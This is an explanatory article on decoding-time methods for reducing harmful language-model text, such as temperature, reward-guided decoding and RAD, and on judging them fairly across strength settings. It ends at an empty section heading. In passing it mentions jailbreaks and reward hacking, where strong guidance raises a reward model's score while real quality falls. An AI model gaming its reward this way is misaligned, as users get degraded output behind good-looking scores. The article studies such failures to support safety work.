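# Reducing harmful language model outputs at decoding time, and comparing methods fairly across their strength settings

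## How decoding works and how its strength is set

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes text one small piece at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, and a separate procedure called decoding uses those probabilities to choose one. Developers who want less harmful text usually train the model further, but they can also change the decoding without retraining the model. They can make decoding choose unlikely words less often, or they can run a second model alongside the first to score possible continuations for safety and make decoding favor those with high scores. Both changes are easy to reverse.

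Each of these methods has a strength setting, a number that controls how strongly it intervenes. Raising it usually makes harmful text rarer, but also tends to make the text duller, less helpful or less like what the original model would have written. A researcher who compares one method at a low setting with another at a high setting therefore learns little about how the methods themselves differ.

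### From scores to a word

A language model generates text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any numbers, including negative ones, so the softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

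In a simplified example, four tokens could follow the words "My new neighbour is". Three are harmless adjectives and the fourth is an insult. Their logits are 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0, and the exponentials of these are about 10, 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 20, gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The arithmetic is the same for a real vocabulary, which is much larger.

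Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, where each token covers a stretch as long as its probability. The dart hits the insult one time in twenty. The model then adds the drawn token to the text, computes new logits for the longer text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. It would never produce the insult here, but greedy text tends to be flat and to fall into loops, since each repetition makes the next one more likely.

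Truncation methods fall between the two. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) defines top-k sampling as keeping the k most likely tokens, setting the probabilities of the others to zero and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum. In the example, setting k = 3 removes the insult and raises the probabilities of the harmless tokens to 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities total at least p. That set may contain one or two tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens and a great many when it is spread out. With p = 0.9, it keeps the same three tokens in the example.

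Truncation is usually meant to improve text quality, and safety is at most a by-product. A model's probabilities for very unlikely tokens are unreliable, and there are so many of these tokens that their combined probability is significant. Aboulalaâ calculates that if 3% of the probability at each step sits on implausible tokens, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. A very small k or p brings back something close to greedy decoding, while a very large one lets the degenerate text back in, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

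Outside developers cannot always use these controls. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that all methods that alter logits need access to them, which in practice means an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Some commercial services are removing even the simple settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of their requests, so the company controls how those models decode.

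### What researchers count as harm and as cost

Researchers commonly test for harm in two ways. In one, the model receives the opening of an ordinary sentence, and a classifier scores the continuation for toxicity, such as insults, slurs or threats. In the other, the model receives a request it ought to refuse, such as one for help making a weapon, and the researchers count how often it complies. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other, because dangerous instructions can be polite.

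Studies also disagree on how to run the second test. Si and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on methods that need no training, 22 of which aimed to reduce unsafe outputs or to resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Some papers used a set of harmful requests named AdvBench, others used HarmBench, and many added their own data. The sets can reflect different notions of safety. For example, one focuses on harmful content, while another includes copyright violations. If one paper reports a harm rate of 4% and another reports 6%, the difference may not show which method is better.

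The side effects are even more varied. Perplexity is a proxy for lost fluency and measures how unlikely a text is under a reference language model. If that model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Incoherent text has high perplexity, but a lower score does not always mean better text, because the repetitive loops of greedy decoding score very low.

Helpfulness is closer to what users care about but harder to measure. Some studies have a language model grade open-ended answers, while others use multiple-choice questions. A related problem is over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. Si and colleagues date that idea to late 2023 and find it largely absent from earlier work, so some older methods may have had more side effects than their results show.

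The third cost is distance from the base model, meaning the language model with no intervention. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Write p(x) for the base model's probability of token x and q(x) for the probability after the intervention. Then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · ln[q(x)/p(x)],

where the sum runs over all tokens and the unit, because of the natural logarithm, is the nat. The divergence is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. It registers every change, including the removal of an insult, so it measures how much a method has altered the output and leaves open whether the alteration did damage.

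Finally, methods differ in how much compute they need. Lowering the temperature adds almost no computation. A reward model that scores 20 candidate tokens at each of 200 steps makes 4,000 evaluations for a single response, though an efficient implementation can share some of the work between them. Si and colleagues found that only a few papers report running time or memory.

### Two formulas

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, describe a decoder as choosing a distribution q over tokens and then sampling from it. On this view, a decoding method is a rule for turning the model's distribution p into q. Two methods matter most here.

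The first is temperature. The decoder divides every logit by a number T before applying softmax. Logits are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant that cancels, so dividing them by T amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T:

q(x) ∝ p(x)^(1/T).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each token by its total over all tokens gives probabilities that sum to one. At T = 1 the distribution is unchanged. Below 1, probability shifts from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and as T approaches zero the result approaches greedy decoding. Above 1, the distribution flattens. Ji and colleagues show that this q is the best compromise between a high average logit and a wide spread over tokens, with T as the weight on spread. Neither aim involves harm, so a lower temperature suppresses harmful tokens only where the base model already gave them low probability.

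Reward guidance brings in information from outside. A reward model is a separate model that reads a text and returns a number for how far the text has some wanted property, here safety or low toxicity. Developers commonly train one on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that the preferred response gets the higher number, or they take a classifier trained on labelled comments. In their survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, also list pre-trained models and external services among the possible guides. With r(x) for the reward and β for the strength setting, the recipe is

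q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βr(x)).

This is the same as adding βr(x) to each logit. At β = 0, the base model's probabilities are unchanged. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring option that the base model could have produced.

The exponential may look arbitrary, but it follows from a reasonable aim. Suppose a developer wants a high average reward and also wants to stay near the base model, and so looks for the q that maximises

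F(q) = Σ q(x)r(x) − (1/β) · KL(q‖p).

The first term is the expected reward and the second is a penalty for distance, which weakens as β rises. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof of what the answer must be. Since r(x) equals (1/β) · ln exp(βr(x)), both terms fit under one logarithm:

F(q) = (1/β) · Σ q(x) · ln[p(x)exp(βr(x))/q(x)].

Now let Z be the sum of p(x)exp(βr(x)) over all tokens, and let q* be the guided distribution, p(x)exp(βr(x))/Z. Replacing p(x)exp(βr(x)) by Z · q*(x) gives

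F(q) = (1/β) · ln Z − (1/β) · KL(q‖q*).

The first part does not depend on q. The second subtracts the KL divergence of q from q*, divided by β, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*. So the guided distribution q* is the unique maximizer, and any other choice falls short by exactly that amount.

The result is much older than language models. Physicists know the distribution as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) describes the literature on fine-tuning language models as having largely rediscovered it. No other distribution at the same KL divergence from the base model as q* can earn a higher expected reward, because it would then have a higher F, which the proof rules out. Varying β therefore traces the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence that any method could achieve, as Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino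 (2026) point out in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*.

They also point out two obstacles. The first is computing Z. The formula applies to single tokens and to whole responses, which are what users read, but for whole responses Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so practical methods have to approximate. Some draw a few complete responses and select among them by reward, while others apply the reward at every token and so have to score unfinished text. The second obstacle is that the reward model only approximates the quality people want. Strong guidance by a faulty reward model leads to reward hacking, where the score keeps rising as the real quality falls.

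### The example worked through

The four tokens in the example have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, respectively. The last token is the insult.

Setting T = 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025. Dividing by their sum, 0.365, gives 0.685, 0.247, 0.062 and 0.007. The insult's probability drops from 5% to about 0.7%, and the KL divergence is about 0.10 nats.

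Setting β = 5 multiplies the original probabilities by e^4.5, e^4, e^3.5 and e^0.5, which are roughly 90, 54.6, 33.1 and 1.65. Dividing the products by their sum, 66.4, gives new probabilities of 0.677, 0.247, 0.075 and 0.0012. The insult's probability falls to about 0.12%, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is again about 0.10 nats.

These numbers also provide a check on the proof. With β = 5, the maximum of F should be (ln 66.4)/5, or 0.839. The base model has an expected reward of 0.800 and no penalty, so its F is 0.800. The distribution at T = 0.5 reaches 0.838, just below the maximum. Greedy decoding gets the highest reward, 0.9, but its KL divergence of 0.69 nats lowers F to 0.761, which is less than the base model's.

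The sizes of T = 0.5 and β = 5 cannot be meaningfully compared. Temperature has a stronger effect as T falls from 1, while reward guidance has a stronger effect as β rises from 0. The size of β also depends on the units of the reward. If the reward model had scored the tokens 90, 80, 70 and 10, a β of 0.05 would have produced the same probabilities. Notation varies too. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses exp(r/β), so the guidance worked out here would be written as β = 0.2, and a larger β would mean weaker guidance. Two settings can be compared only by their effects, meaning how much harm remains and what is given up to reduce it.

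### Operating points and trade-off curves

An operating point is one method at one setting, together with the harm and drawbacks measured at that setting. Any number of operating points can be computed from the four-token example.

| Setting | Probability of the insult | KL divergence (nats) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (T = 1, β = 0) | 5.0% | 0 | 0.800 |
| T = 0.7 | 2.2% | 0.025 | 0.833 |
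| T = 0.5 | 0.68% | 0.099 | 0.858 |
| T = 0.25 | 0.009% | 0.363 | 0.887 |
| β = 1 | 2.5% | 0.011 | 0.824 |
| β = 2 | 1.2% | 0.032 | 0.838 |
| β = 5 | 0.12% | 0.101 | 0.859 |
| β = 10 | 0.003% | 0.221 | 0.876 |
| Top-k with k = 3 | 0% | 0.051 | 0.837 |

A method's trade-off curve plots harm against KL divergence from the base model across the method's strength settings. Both curves here start at the base model and slope down to the right. Comparing one arbitrary setting of each method could favour either one. Temperature looks far safer when T = 0.25 is compared with β = 2, but reward guidance looks far safer when T = 0.7 is compared with β = 5. For these four tokens, the reward-guided curve is lower throughout. At about 0.10 nats, temperature leaves the insult more than five times as likely as reward guidance does. Setting β = 1 reduces the insult's probability nearly as much as T = 0.7 does,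 with less than half the KL divergence.

In the last row of the table, cutting the list to three tokens eliminates the insult at a KL divergence of 0.051 nats, whereas guidance by the exponential formula does not eliminate it at any finite β. This is consistent with the proof that guidance is optimal, because the proof concerns expected reward, and on that measure β = 2 does slightly better than truncation at a smaller KL divergence. The reward model also scores the first harmless adjective higher than the third, so part of the KL divergence under guidance comes from a difference in reward unrelated to harm. Which method looks best can therefore depend on whether the vertical axis shows reward or harm.

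The example also favors temperature and truncation, because the insult is the least likely token. If it were the most likely, lowering T would make it more common. The example favors reward guidance too, because the rewards are correct by construction.

An insult is much more likely over a full response than at a single step. If a response had 100 steps, each with the same four options, the base model would produce at least one insult in 99% of responses. That figure would fall to about 50% at T = 0.5 and about 12% at β = 5. The KL divergence also accumulates, from 0.10 nats per step to about 10 nats per response, so per-token and per-response divergences belong on different axes.

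People often choose a strength setting without measuring how results vary across settings. The survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues describes the search for a good temperature as ad hoc experimentation for each application. Published evaluations can also cover too few settings. Si and colleagues ran eight training-free methods on four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that those acting on the output bring modest gains in safety, typically with little loss of usefulness. A very effective method at a low setting would give the same result, so only tests at more settings could distinguish it from a weak method.

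## Reward-augmented decoding on a toxicity benchmark

Reward guidance can work one token at a time if the reward model can score unfinished text. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, built such a system, RAD, and tested it on a standard toxicity benchmark. The main test used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, so the absolute numbers are mostly of historical interest. The paper remains useful because it gives results for 14 combinations of settings, enough to draw RAD's trade-off curve. Researchers still use RAD as a baseline.

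### How RAD chooses a token

At each step, RAD keeps only the k tokens with the highest logits, as in top-k sampling. It appends each candidate to the text so far, and the reward model scores each resulting text between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less toxic text. RAD then adds β times each candidate's score to its logit, applies softmax to the k sums and samples one token.

Suppose two candidates have equal logits and β = 10. If one scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, the first becomes e^8, or about 3,000, times as likely as the second. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.88, it becomes only 1.2 times as likely. So at low settings, RAD has a strong effect when scores differ clearly and little effect when they are close.

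The reward model is GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, modified to output a single number instead of logits. Deng and Raffel trained it on two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Since RAD needs scores for unfinished text, they trained the model to predict a comment's rating from every opening portion of the comment. Errors on longer portions counted more. In a 20-token comment, an error after the last token counted 20 times as much as one after the first.

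Scoring k candidates at every step would take a lot of computation with many classifiers. In a language model that reads in both directions, each token's representation depends on the tokens before and after it, so adding a token at the end changes all the representations and the model has to process the whole text again. RAD uses a one-directional model, in which each representation depends only on earlier tokens, so it can store the representations it has already computed and process only the new candidate. For 20 candidates at each of 20 steps, ignoring the prompt, this cuts the work from 4,200 token computations to 400. In general, the computation for m steps grows with km instead of km².

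The reward model can still add a lot of computation when the language model is small. It needs about 0.17 billion arithmetic operations per token, or 3.4 billion for 20 candidates, while GPT-2 Large needs 1.42 billion, so the total is 3.4 times that of ordinary decoding. LLaMA 65B, a model with 65 billion parameters, needs about 129 billion operations per token, so the same reward model raises the total to only 1.03 times that of ordinary decoding. These figures exclude memory use. Storing representations for k candidates takes up space on the processor, which reduces how much text it can generate at once.

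### The test and the earlier methods

Gehman and colleagues released the benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, in 2020. It contains about 100,000 pieces of text, whose openings serve as prompts. The RAD test used 10,000 nontoxic prompts. GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective, a Google service, rated each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1.

The average maximum toxicity is the score of the worst of the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. Both measures depend only on the worst continuation for each prompt, so they can be high even when toxic text is uncommon. If each continuation independently had a 1.2% chance of being toxic, the toxic rate would be about 26%. The measure of fluency is perplexity under GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family.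 The measure of diversity is the number of distinct two-token and three-token sequences, divided by the length of the text.

Deng and Raffel compared RAD with several earlier methods that leave the language model's parameters unchanged. One was Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), which Dathathri and colleagues introduced in 2020. At each step, PPLM applies a small classifier to the language model's internal state and adjusts that state to make the desired label more likely. The language model then recomputes its probabilities. The additional passes through the model quadruple the computation needed for decoding, regardless of the model's size.

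GeDi (Krause et al., 2021) uses a second language model that can be conditioned to generate either toxic or non-toxic text. GeDi compares each possible next token's probability under the two conditions. By Bayes' rule, a token that is much more likely in toxic text is evidence that the passage is turning toxic, so GeDi lowers its probability.

DExperts (Liu et al., 2021) uses two additional models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. It subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and adds a multiple of the difference to the original logits. This favors tokens to which the expert assigns a higher probability than the anti-expert does. GeDi and DExperts score the entire vocabulary with one pass through each version of the extra model, whereas RAD has to process every candidate token separately. On GPT-2 Large, GeDi and DExperts multiply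 the computation needed for decoding by 1.9 and 3.0, respectively.

### The results and the comparison

The first table shows RAD's results at each setting, with the figure for k = 20 before the figure for k = 50.

| β | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 / 0.267 | 7.6% / 6.9% | 12.5 / 16.9 |
| 20 | 0.232 / 0.233 | 4.2% / 3.5% | 12.6 / 17.0 |
| 30 | 0.211 / 0.210 | 2.6% / 2.2% | 12.7 / 17.3 |
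| 50 | 0.183 / 0.183 | 1.4% / 1.1% | 13.1 / 17.6 |
| 100 | 0.148 / 0.146 | 0.5% / 0.4% | 13.7 / 19.0 |
| 200 | 0.114 / 0.112 | 0.2% / 0.1% | 15.9 / 23.6 |
| 300 | 0.099 / 0.099 | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20.0 / 32.8 |

The second covers the base model and some of the alternatives. Rectification, another decoding method, lowers a token's probability according to the estimated risk that the text will become toxic. Quark trains the language model further.

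| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| PPLM | 0.376 | 24.0% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 5.5% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 2.1% | 32.4 |
| Rectification | 0.180 | 1.4% | 25.1 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

With k = 20 candidates, raising β from 10 to 100 cut the toxic rate from 7.6% to 0.5% and increased perplexity by little more than one point. Raising β to 300 cut the toxic rate by only another 0.4 percentage points and took perplexity to 20. Diversity fell slowly, from 0.81 distinct two-token sequences per token at β = 10 to 0.76 at β = 300, compared with 0.85 for the base model. Using 50 candidates instead of 20 hardly affected toxicity, but it admitted less likely words and raised perplexity by about a third at β = 10.

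At k = 20 and β = 100, RAD has lower toxicity and lower perplexity than every other decoding method in the table. It also roughly matches Quark without retraining the language model. However, the comparison is uneven because the table reports RAD at 14 settings and each other method at one, even though GeDi and DExperts also have adjustable strength. The table supports the conclusion that RAD beat DExperts at the strength the DExperts developers chose. A weaker setting would have made the DExperts text more fluent, but the table doesn't show how toxic that text would have been.

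The perplexities may not be comparable either. Deng and Raffel took most of the results for competing methods from earlier papers. They recomputed toxicity for most methods, because Perspective's scoring changes over time, but apparently kept the old perplexities. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, later ran several of the same methods on GPT-2 Large with identical sampling settings. On non-toxic prompts, they measured a perplexity of 24.9 for the base model, more than twice the figure in the RAD paper. They measured 67.0 for DExperts, compared with 32.4 in the RAD paper, and 25.5 for GeDi, compared with 60.0. Because the ranking of these two methods reversed, the large fluency gaps in the RAD table deserve little weight.

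It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the reward model. At β = 0, RAD is still top-k sampling, which removes unlikely tokens, some of them toxic. The base model seems to have used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, as the raw LLaMA models did in a later experiment in the paper. The drop in toxic rate from 25.7% to 7.6% therefore combines the effect of changing the sampler with that of raising β from 0 to 10. A control at β = 0 would separate the two effects, but the paper does not include one.

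The toxic rate nearly halved between β = 10 and β = 20 at both values of k. If raising β from 0 to 10 had the same effect, the rate at β = 0 would be about 14%, and the change of sampler would explain nearly two-thirds of the initial drop. But the first ten units probably had a larger effect, since the effect of each increase shrinks along the rest of the curve, so the sampler's share could be much smaller or even zero.

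The reward model certainly accounts for some of the reduction in toxicity. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) reran RAD on 1,199 especially difficult prompts from the same benchmark at a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, a model nearly always picks one of its few most likely tokens, so truncation can change little. The toxic rate of GPT-2 Large fell from 63.9% to 40.1% at β = 10 and to 12.0% at β = 50.

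A value of β that suits one model may be too weak for another. With k = 20 and β = 100, the toxic rate was 0.5% for GPT-2 Large but 8.1% for LLaMA 65B. Getting LLaMA 65B down to 1.9% took β = 500, at which its perplexity was 28.6, compared with 10.4 for the raw model. Deng and Raffel suspect that the difference between the models comes from tokenization. GPT-2 Small splits text into the same tokens as GPT-2 Large, but LLaMA splits it differently, which may distort the scores. The very low overhead of 1.03 times is for LLaMA 65B, on which RAD worked less well.

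### Why fluency collapses at high strength

Under very strong guidance, tiny differences in score can determine what the model writes. The difference between scores of 0.90 and 0.88 hardly mattered at β = 10, but at β = 300 it multiplies the higher-scoring candidate's probability relative to the other by e^6, or about 400. Differences that small may be noise. On test comments, RAD's reward model had a mean squared error of 0.0147, or a typical error of about 0.12. Much of this error cancels out because competing candidates share nearly all their text, but the rest can still outweigh the higher probability the language model gives to a word that fits.

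Truncation limits the loss of fluency because RAD can only choose among the k most likely tokens, however high β is. This is why perplexity at β = 300 reached only 20 with k = 20 but 33 with k = 50.

Beyond some point, increasing RAD's strength may not lower toxicity further. Saglam and Kalogerias also ran RAD on BOLD, a set of 23,679 prompts that seldom lead to toxic text. For GPT-2 Large, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.059 without guidance to 0.031 at β = 100, then rose to 0.035 at β = 500. Perplexity rose from 5.2 at β = 100 to 9.4 at β = 500. The increase in toxicity is small, but it is consistent with reward hacking, because RAD maximized the score from its own reward model, while toxicity was measured with Perspective.

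The same bend in the curve appears with DeStein, which edits the language model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) rather than its logits. Li and colleagues, who proposed the method, generated 10,000 texts with GPT-2 Large, picked out the 500 most toxic and asked GPT-4 to rewrite them politely. They then recorded the model's activations on both versions for a small sample of these pairs (20 for GPT-2 Large) and averaged the differences. During generation, DeStein adds a multiple of this average difference to the activations, giving more weight to the parts of the network that best separate toxic from non-toxic text. The multiple, α, is the strength setting.

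They tested four values of α on 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts.

| α | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.426 | 33% | 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.270 | 11% | 32.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.203 | 4% | 39.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.107 | 1% | 66.4 |

For each 0.01 reduction in average maximum toxicity, DeStein's perplexity rose by about 0.3 points between α = 0.1 and α = 0.3, and by 2.8 points between α = 0.4 and α = 0.6. This rate rose even more steeply for RAD with k = 20, from 0.06 points between β = 10 and β = 50 to 2.7 points between β = 200 and β = 300. DeStein's diversity measures stayed almost constant even though its perplexity more than doubled.

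Li and colleagues argue that logit-based methods inevitably collapse as their strength rises, and that editing activations largely avoids the problem. However, they tabulate results across a range of strengths only for DeStein. They say DeStein's fluency also breaks down eventually, though only after toxicity has fallen to about 0.03, a level they consider imperceptible. That may be a good reason to use DeStein, but it does not show that RAD or DExperts would have collapsed sooner.

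### What a score for unfinished text should mean

RAD's reward model was trained on the openings of comments. Some later systems instead scored partial responses with a reward model trained on complete ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such a model may give partial responses arbitrary scores, because training on pairs of complete responses does not constrain the scores of partial ones.

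Training on unfinished text requires choosing how to score it. Controlled decoding, a 2024 method by Mudgal and colleagues, scores an unfinished response by the average reward it would earn if the base model completed it. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue for using the reward of the best possible completion instead. In their example, the base model's completions of one opening earn a reward of 6 half the time and −6 the other half, while its completions of a second opening always earn 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding favors the second opening, even though only the first can lead to the best response.

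They regard this as a flaw, since the score depends on the behavior of the model that guidance is supposed to improve. The exponential formula for whole responses only partly supports this view. It weights an opening by its probability under the base model times the average of exp(βr) over the base model's completions. If the two openings are equally probable, then at β = 0.1 these averages are about 1.19 for the first and 1.49 for the second, so the second is more likely. At β = 1 they are about 202 and 55, so the first is more likely. Average reward is therefore a good guide when guidance is weak, and the best-case reward is a good guide when guidance is strong enough to steer the response away from the bad ending.

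Almost any opening can be continued harmlessly, even one that the base model usually continues with abuse. A high best-case score therefore offers little assurance that the output will be harmless unless later guidance is reliable.

Rashid and colleagues trained a reward model, FaRMA, so that the score of an unfinished response matches the score of its best next token. FaRMA also scores every token in the vocabulary at once, which avoids RAD's other problem, the separate calculation for each candidate. Their tests measured average reward and generation time but not toxicity. When a language model with one billion parameters summarized forum posts, FaRMA raised the average reward over 100 examples from 0.98 to 2.05. It took 5 minutes, while three methods that score candidates separately took 29 to 32 minutes and reached rewards between 1.15 and 1.56.

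The comparison with another method, CARDS, depended on CARDS's strength setting. CARDS generates text in pieces and rejects any piece whose reward is below a threshold, and raising that threshold makes the method stronger. The researchers first set the threshold to the average reward of a model that had received further training. CARDS then reached a reward of 1.73 in 17 minutes, which was both lower and slower than FaRMA. In an appendix, roughly doubling the threshold raised the reward to 2.16 in 45 minutes, and doubling it again raised it to 2.60 in 78 minutes. FaRMA is much faster, but CARDS reaches a higher reward once its threshold is high enough. The researchers do not report FaRMA's β, so its result is a single point at an unknown strength.

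### Guidance without a reward model

Other recent methods avoid training a reward model. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for detoxification with self-constrained decoding, uses differences between a language model's own layers. A model normally calculates its next-token probabilities from the last layer, but provisional probabilities can be read from any earlier one. DSCD first finds a "toxic" layer, where the internal states for a safe and an unsafe response differ most. It then finds a "safety" layer, whose next-token probabilities are furthest from the toxic layer's, and a "hallucination" layer, whose probabilities are furthest from the final output.

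DSCD estimates what the model would write if its output were toxic or hallucinated. To do this, it adds the probabilities from the toxic and hallucination layers and subtracts those from the safety layer. It then favors tokens whose final probability is high relative to this estimate. To avoid choosing very unlikely tokens, it considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability.

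The test used SafeEdit, a set of harmful requests written to get past safeguards, so the results provide little evidence about toxic continuations of ordinary sentences. DSCD raised the average share of Llama 2 7B Chat's responses that a classifier judged safe from 57.5% to 65.9%. A faster version, which fixes the toxic layer in advance, reached 62.1%. The fluency score, for which higher is better, fell from 7.33 to 6.87 with DSCD and 6.71 with the faster version. DINM, which edits the model's parameters, reached 95.2% safe responses with a fluency score of 5.85. Dong and colleagues fixed the cutoff at a tenth and gave the correction no adjustable weight, so their results cannot show how much fluency DSCD would lose if it got closer to DINM's level of safety.

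Saglam and Kalogerias's method, TIDE, alters the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, and leaves decoding unchanged. The model first writes a continuation, and Perspective scores its toxicity. TIDE then adds small random changes to the embeddings, generates a continuation for each altered version and checks which changes lowered toxicity. It uses these results to choose a direction in which to move the embeddings, then generates a new continuation and scores it. Every prompt gets at least one such adjustment, and if the score is still 0.5 or more, the process repeats, up to about ten times. The changes are small enough that the embeddings still correspond to the words of the original prompt.

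On the 1,199 difficult prompts, with GPT-2 Large at a temperature of 0.1 and three continuations per prompt, TIDE had an average maximum toxicity of 0.156 and a perplexity of 5.53. RAD at β = 50 had almost the same perplexity, 5.50, but a higher average maximum toxicity, 0.209. The gap in toxic rate was much larger, with 0.3% for TIDE and 12.0% for RAD. But TIDE queries Perspective as it runs and stops when the score falls below 0.5, the same threshold that defines the toxic rate, so a low toxic rate is to be expected.

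Saglam and Kalogerias checked for this by rescoring the continuations with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. TIDE's lead over RAD shrank on GPT-2 Large, where TIDE scored 0.114 and RAD scored 0.121. The scores were 0.123 and 0.127 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.112 and 0.145 on Gemma 2 2B. The largest difference was on Qwen3 4B, where TIDE scored 0.091 and RAD scored 0.237. The RAD setting closest to TIDE in perplexity on that model was β = 10, the weakest in the study. TIDE appears to have a real advantage at matched perplexity, but it is very small on GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.1 8B.

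The methods also received different amounts of tuning. For TIDE, the researchers searched a grid of 126 combinations of settings on about 100 highly toxic GPT-2 prompts, then ran a rescaled version of the grid for each of the other models. They ran RAD at six values of β and left GeDi, DExperts, DeStein and one other method at their default settings. TIDE has at least two settings that control its strength, although the researchers describe it as having no explicit trade-off parameter. In their sensitivity test, keeping the embeddings closer to the original made the text more fluent and more toxic. The other setting is the stopping threshold of 0.5, since a lower threshold would require more changes.

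TIDE is also slower, taking about 9 seconds per prompt on Llama 3.1 8B compared with 1 second for RAD. On GPT-2 Large, at a temperature of 1.0 with 25 continuations per prompt, TIDE reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.324 at a perplexity of 14.0, while RAD at β = 100 reached 0.366 at a perplexity of 12.2. No higher β was tested at this temperature, so there is no RAD result at TIDE's perplexity.

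## Lowering the temperature: when it reduces harm and when it does not

Lowering the temperature takes one extra division per logit and needs no second model or data about harm. It therefore uses the fewest resources of any intervention and is the natural baseline for the others. RAD more than triples the computation needed to decode with GPT-2 Large, which is justified only if a lower temperature cannot reduce harm as much for the same loss of quality. Deng and Raffel's main comparison does not show whether it can, because it includes no run of GPT-2 Large at a lower temperature.

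How strong this baseline is depends largely on the prompt.

### Story ideas and toxic openings

In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) generated text of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large and CTRL (1.6 billion parameters) and scored it with Perspective. The prompts were 5,000 neutral story ideas and the 5,000 most toxic openings in RealToxicityPrompts.

Lowering the temperature reduced both models' average toxicity on the story ideas but increased it on the toxic openings. Results with top-p sampling help explain the difference. On the story ideas, raising p added no toxicity until p reached 0.9 for GPT-2 Large and 0.8 for CTRL, which suggests that most of the toxic tokens were in the least likely 10% or 20% of the distribution. Lowering the temperature shifts probability from these unlikely tokens to the most likely ones, which include toxic tokens after a toxic opening.

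Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-2 spreads its probability more evenly over tokens than its training text does. Rare toxic words are therefore more likely to appear in its output than in the original text, whose average toxicity was only 0.133. With top-k sampling at k = 10, GPT-2 Large scored 0.216 on the story ideas. On such prompts, lowering the temperature partly corrects the model's overly even spread of probability.

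The reversal on toxic prompts looks small for top-k sampling. Reducing k from 40 to 10, which restricts the model to its most likely tokens, raised average toxicity only from 0.470 to 0.492. The choice of prompt mattered far more, and the researchers concluded that decoding settings alone could not reduce toxicity to an acceptable level. They then trained a copy of GPT-2 on toxic text and used it to re-rank the ten most likely tokens, favoring tokens that the toxic copy gave low probability. This cut average toxicity to 0.140 on the story ideas and 0.261 on the toxic openings. Unlike temperature, the toxic copy supplies information about which tokens are toxic, so it can help on both kinds of prompt.

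Later models similarly do not benefit from low temperatures on toxic prompts. *DecodingTrust* (2023) compared greedy decoding with unrestricted sampling on 1,200 highly toxic prompts. With one wording of the instructions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.15 with greedy decoding and 0.12 with sampling, and GPT-4 scored 0.17 and 0.16. With another wording, GPT-4 scored 0.39 and 0.40. Low temperatures look slightly better on a broader mix of prompts. In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) found that the base LLaMA model was more toxic on four of six sets of prompts at T = 1.0 with p = 0.9 than at T = 0.7 with k = 40. But they also changed the truncation, so either change could explain the difference.

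### The four-token example with a likely insult

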